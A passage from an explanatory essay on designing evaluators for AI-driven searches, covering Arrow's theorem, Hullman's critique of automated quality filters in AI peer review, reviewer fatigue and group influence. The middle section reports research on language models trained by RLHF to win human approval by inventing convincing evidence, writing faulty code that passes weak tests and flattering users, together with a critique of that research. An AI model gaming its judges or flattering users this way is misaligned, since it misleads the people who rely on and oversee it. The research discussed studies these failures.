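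This approach can handle disagreement about how much each factor matters because nobody has to accept a common set of weights, but it cannot account for a factor missing from all the models. The study involved a small number of people at one charity, and the test on past donations measured fairness with some of the same factors the models used.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Every way of combining rankings has some awkward property. Suppose that three participants rank shelter A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. A Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points gives:

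| Shelter | Points when all three are available | Points when C is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
| C | 2 | – |

B beats A when C is available but loses to A when C is not, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority voting between pairs avoids this reversal but can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

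The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. Take any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. The rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

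The theorem still allows group decisions to be meaningful and some voting rules to be better than others. With only two options, majority voting meets all three conditions. It also gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of people order the options along one shared dimension, such as cost, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Arrow's result also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If people can say how strongly they prefer one option, other rules become possible, but somebody has to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

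The second condition matters most for an evolving search, because new candidates arrive all the time. Under a Borda count, adding a new program can reverse the order of two old ones. Comparing every program with the same fixed set of reference programs would prevent this, but the ranking would then depend on which reference programs were chosen. Arrow's theorem also does not address whether people's preferences are well informed.

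### Machine-checkable signs of good science

Scientists disagree about which signs of quality an evaluator should reward, and AI reviewers have made the question more urgent. Hullman (2026) distinguishes two uses of automated checks in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it is presented as, for example whether its references exist and its code produces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data) to judge how credible or valuable the research is.

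Hullman accepts the first use. A search that writes papers should include a check for invented references. Hullman objects to the second use when a tool's builders do not explain why the sign should inform the decision.

There is a good case for automated checks. Reviewers have too many papers and too little time, and an analysis of 201 articles that Hullman cites found that only 5% of individual reviewers mentioned looking at the preregistration. A program could look at every preregistration. AI also makes it easy to try many analyses and report the one that gives the desired result, so supporters of stricter checks want papers to show that a result survives many reasonable ways of analysing the data. Economics papers now report about 50 of these robustness checks, but according to one model they would need about 7,000 to keep the rate of false findings the same.

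Hullman replies that a result which holds in 90% of analyses does not have a 90% chance of being true, because the analyses are not a random sample and experts disagree about which of them belong in the set. Successful replication is not a reliable sign either. A machine learning method can beat its rivals repeatedly because test questions leaked into its training data, and a real improvement can fail to show up on a small benchmark. A filter may also reject promising but immature ideas. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was at first less accurate than the one it eventually replaced.

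Another worry is that researchers will put their effort into whatever the filter measures. Some critics want to suspend AI reviewing until someone shows that authors cannot game it. Hullman thinks that standard is impossible to meet and asks tool builders to specify what a check detects, what it is evidence of, which decision it should affect, when it fails and how authors may adapt to it.

This is useful because the same check can help answer one question but not another. In the paper's example, a model fitted to psychology studies, a statistically significant result or a successful replication helped identify studies with a strong signal relative to noise, but neither helped decide whether the reported effect had the right direction.

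Hullman offers arguments and examples but does not show that epistemic filters have already slowed research. Human reviewers also rely on rough signs of quality, often in a hurry, so a flawed automated check may still improve on current review. But a tool that many journals share would repeat the same mistake across a whole field. Leaving the final decision to a person does not remove this risk, because the tool's warnings influence what the person looks at.

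### Training that misleads human judges

A search can exploit flaws in human judgement as well as gaps in code. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating a language model's answers tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A system optimised against those grades could score higher by adding references that nobody checks.

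In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model that imitates people's judgements. In the first task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

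People then judged the outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
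| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the second row, people did worse than chance. After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed all the tests the judges wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the cause proposed in the earlier paper. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It could not learn to answer correctly in those cases, and the reward models could reward arguments only for how convincing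 they sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using the full text and a newer language model, which they prompted for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the other two experiments, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

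Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common practice, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. But their own judges had the passage, even if they could only skim it.

The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these models. But the results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because an implementation error seems to have made persuasion the only way to earn a higher reward. The critics agree that optimising for approval can lead to misleading behaviour, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

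*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

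Human approval is therefore a poor held-out test of a system trained to win it. Judges with more time, the source material and a way to run programs would be harder to mislead, but they would cost more and could assess fewer candidates.

### Fatigue, influence and authority

EvalGen's grading screen has a button labelled "I'm Tired". Some users stopped after ten grades, while others went on for up to ten minutes. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of ten will not include it about 60% of the time. A sample of 20, which one participant thought should be the minimum, will still not include it about 36% of the time. A person who stops early may believe that their criteria have settled only because they have not yet seen the next problem.

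Fatigue can also add to the workload that causes it. Hullman describes a "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers make noisier decisions, which encourages authors to submit more low-quality papers. People judging the results of a search could face a similar problem if it produces candidates faster than they can read them. Asking them to grade only the candidates on which two plausible evaluators disagree would save effort, but would miss any fault that both evaluators overlook.

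*Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that the leader of a design team often started the episodes in which the team revised its problem and solution together. This is not necessarily a fault, since a leader may know more than the others, but the final criteria can look like a group decision when they mostly follow one person's suggestions. *WeBuildAI* made differences in influence visible by giving each stakeholder group an explicit share of the vote, with the largest share going to the charity's staff. The researchers still decided which factors the models could use.

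Whether one person may change the criteria alone depends on who is affected by the result. When Bérczi stopped requiring the rank to fall at every step, the project was Bérczi's own and the new goal could still lead to a proof. A chemist who adds an objective during one of SAGA's co-pilot runs is in a similar position if the molecules are for the chemist's own project. But the builders of a reviewing tool set criteria for authors who have no say in them.

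The people who discover an undecided requirement need not be the ones who settle it. The designer who wanted to change the train's toilets had found a real question about what the project should include, and asked to talk to the railway before going further. Similarly, an agent or engineer revising an evaluator could fix obvious omissions at once but refer questions of value to the people affected, with a few candidate solutions that show what each answer would mean. Seeing the candidates may change those people's minds, so they also need a way to reopen the decision.
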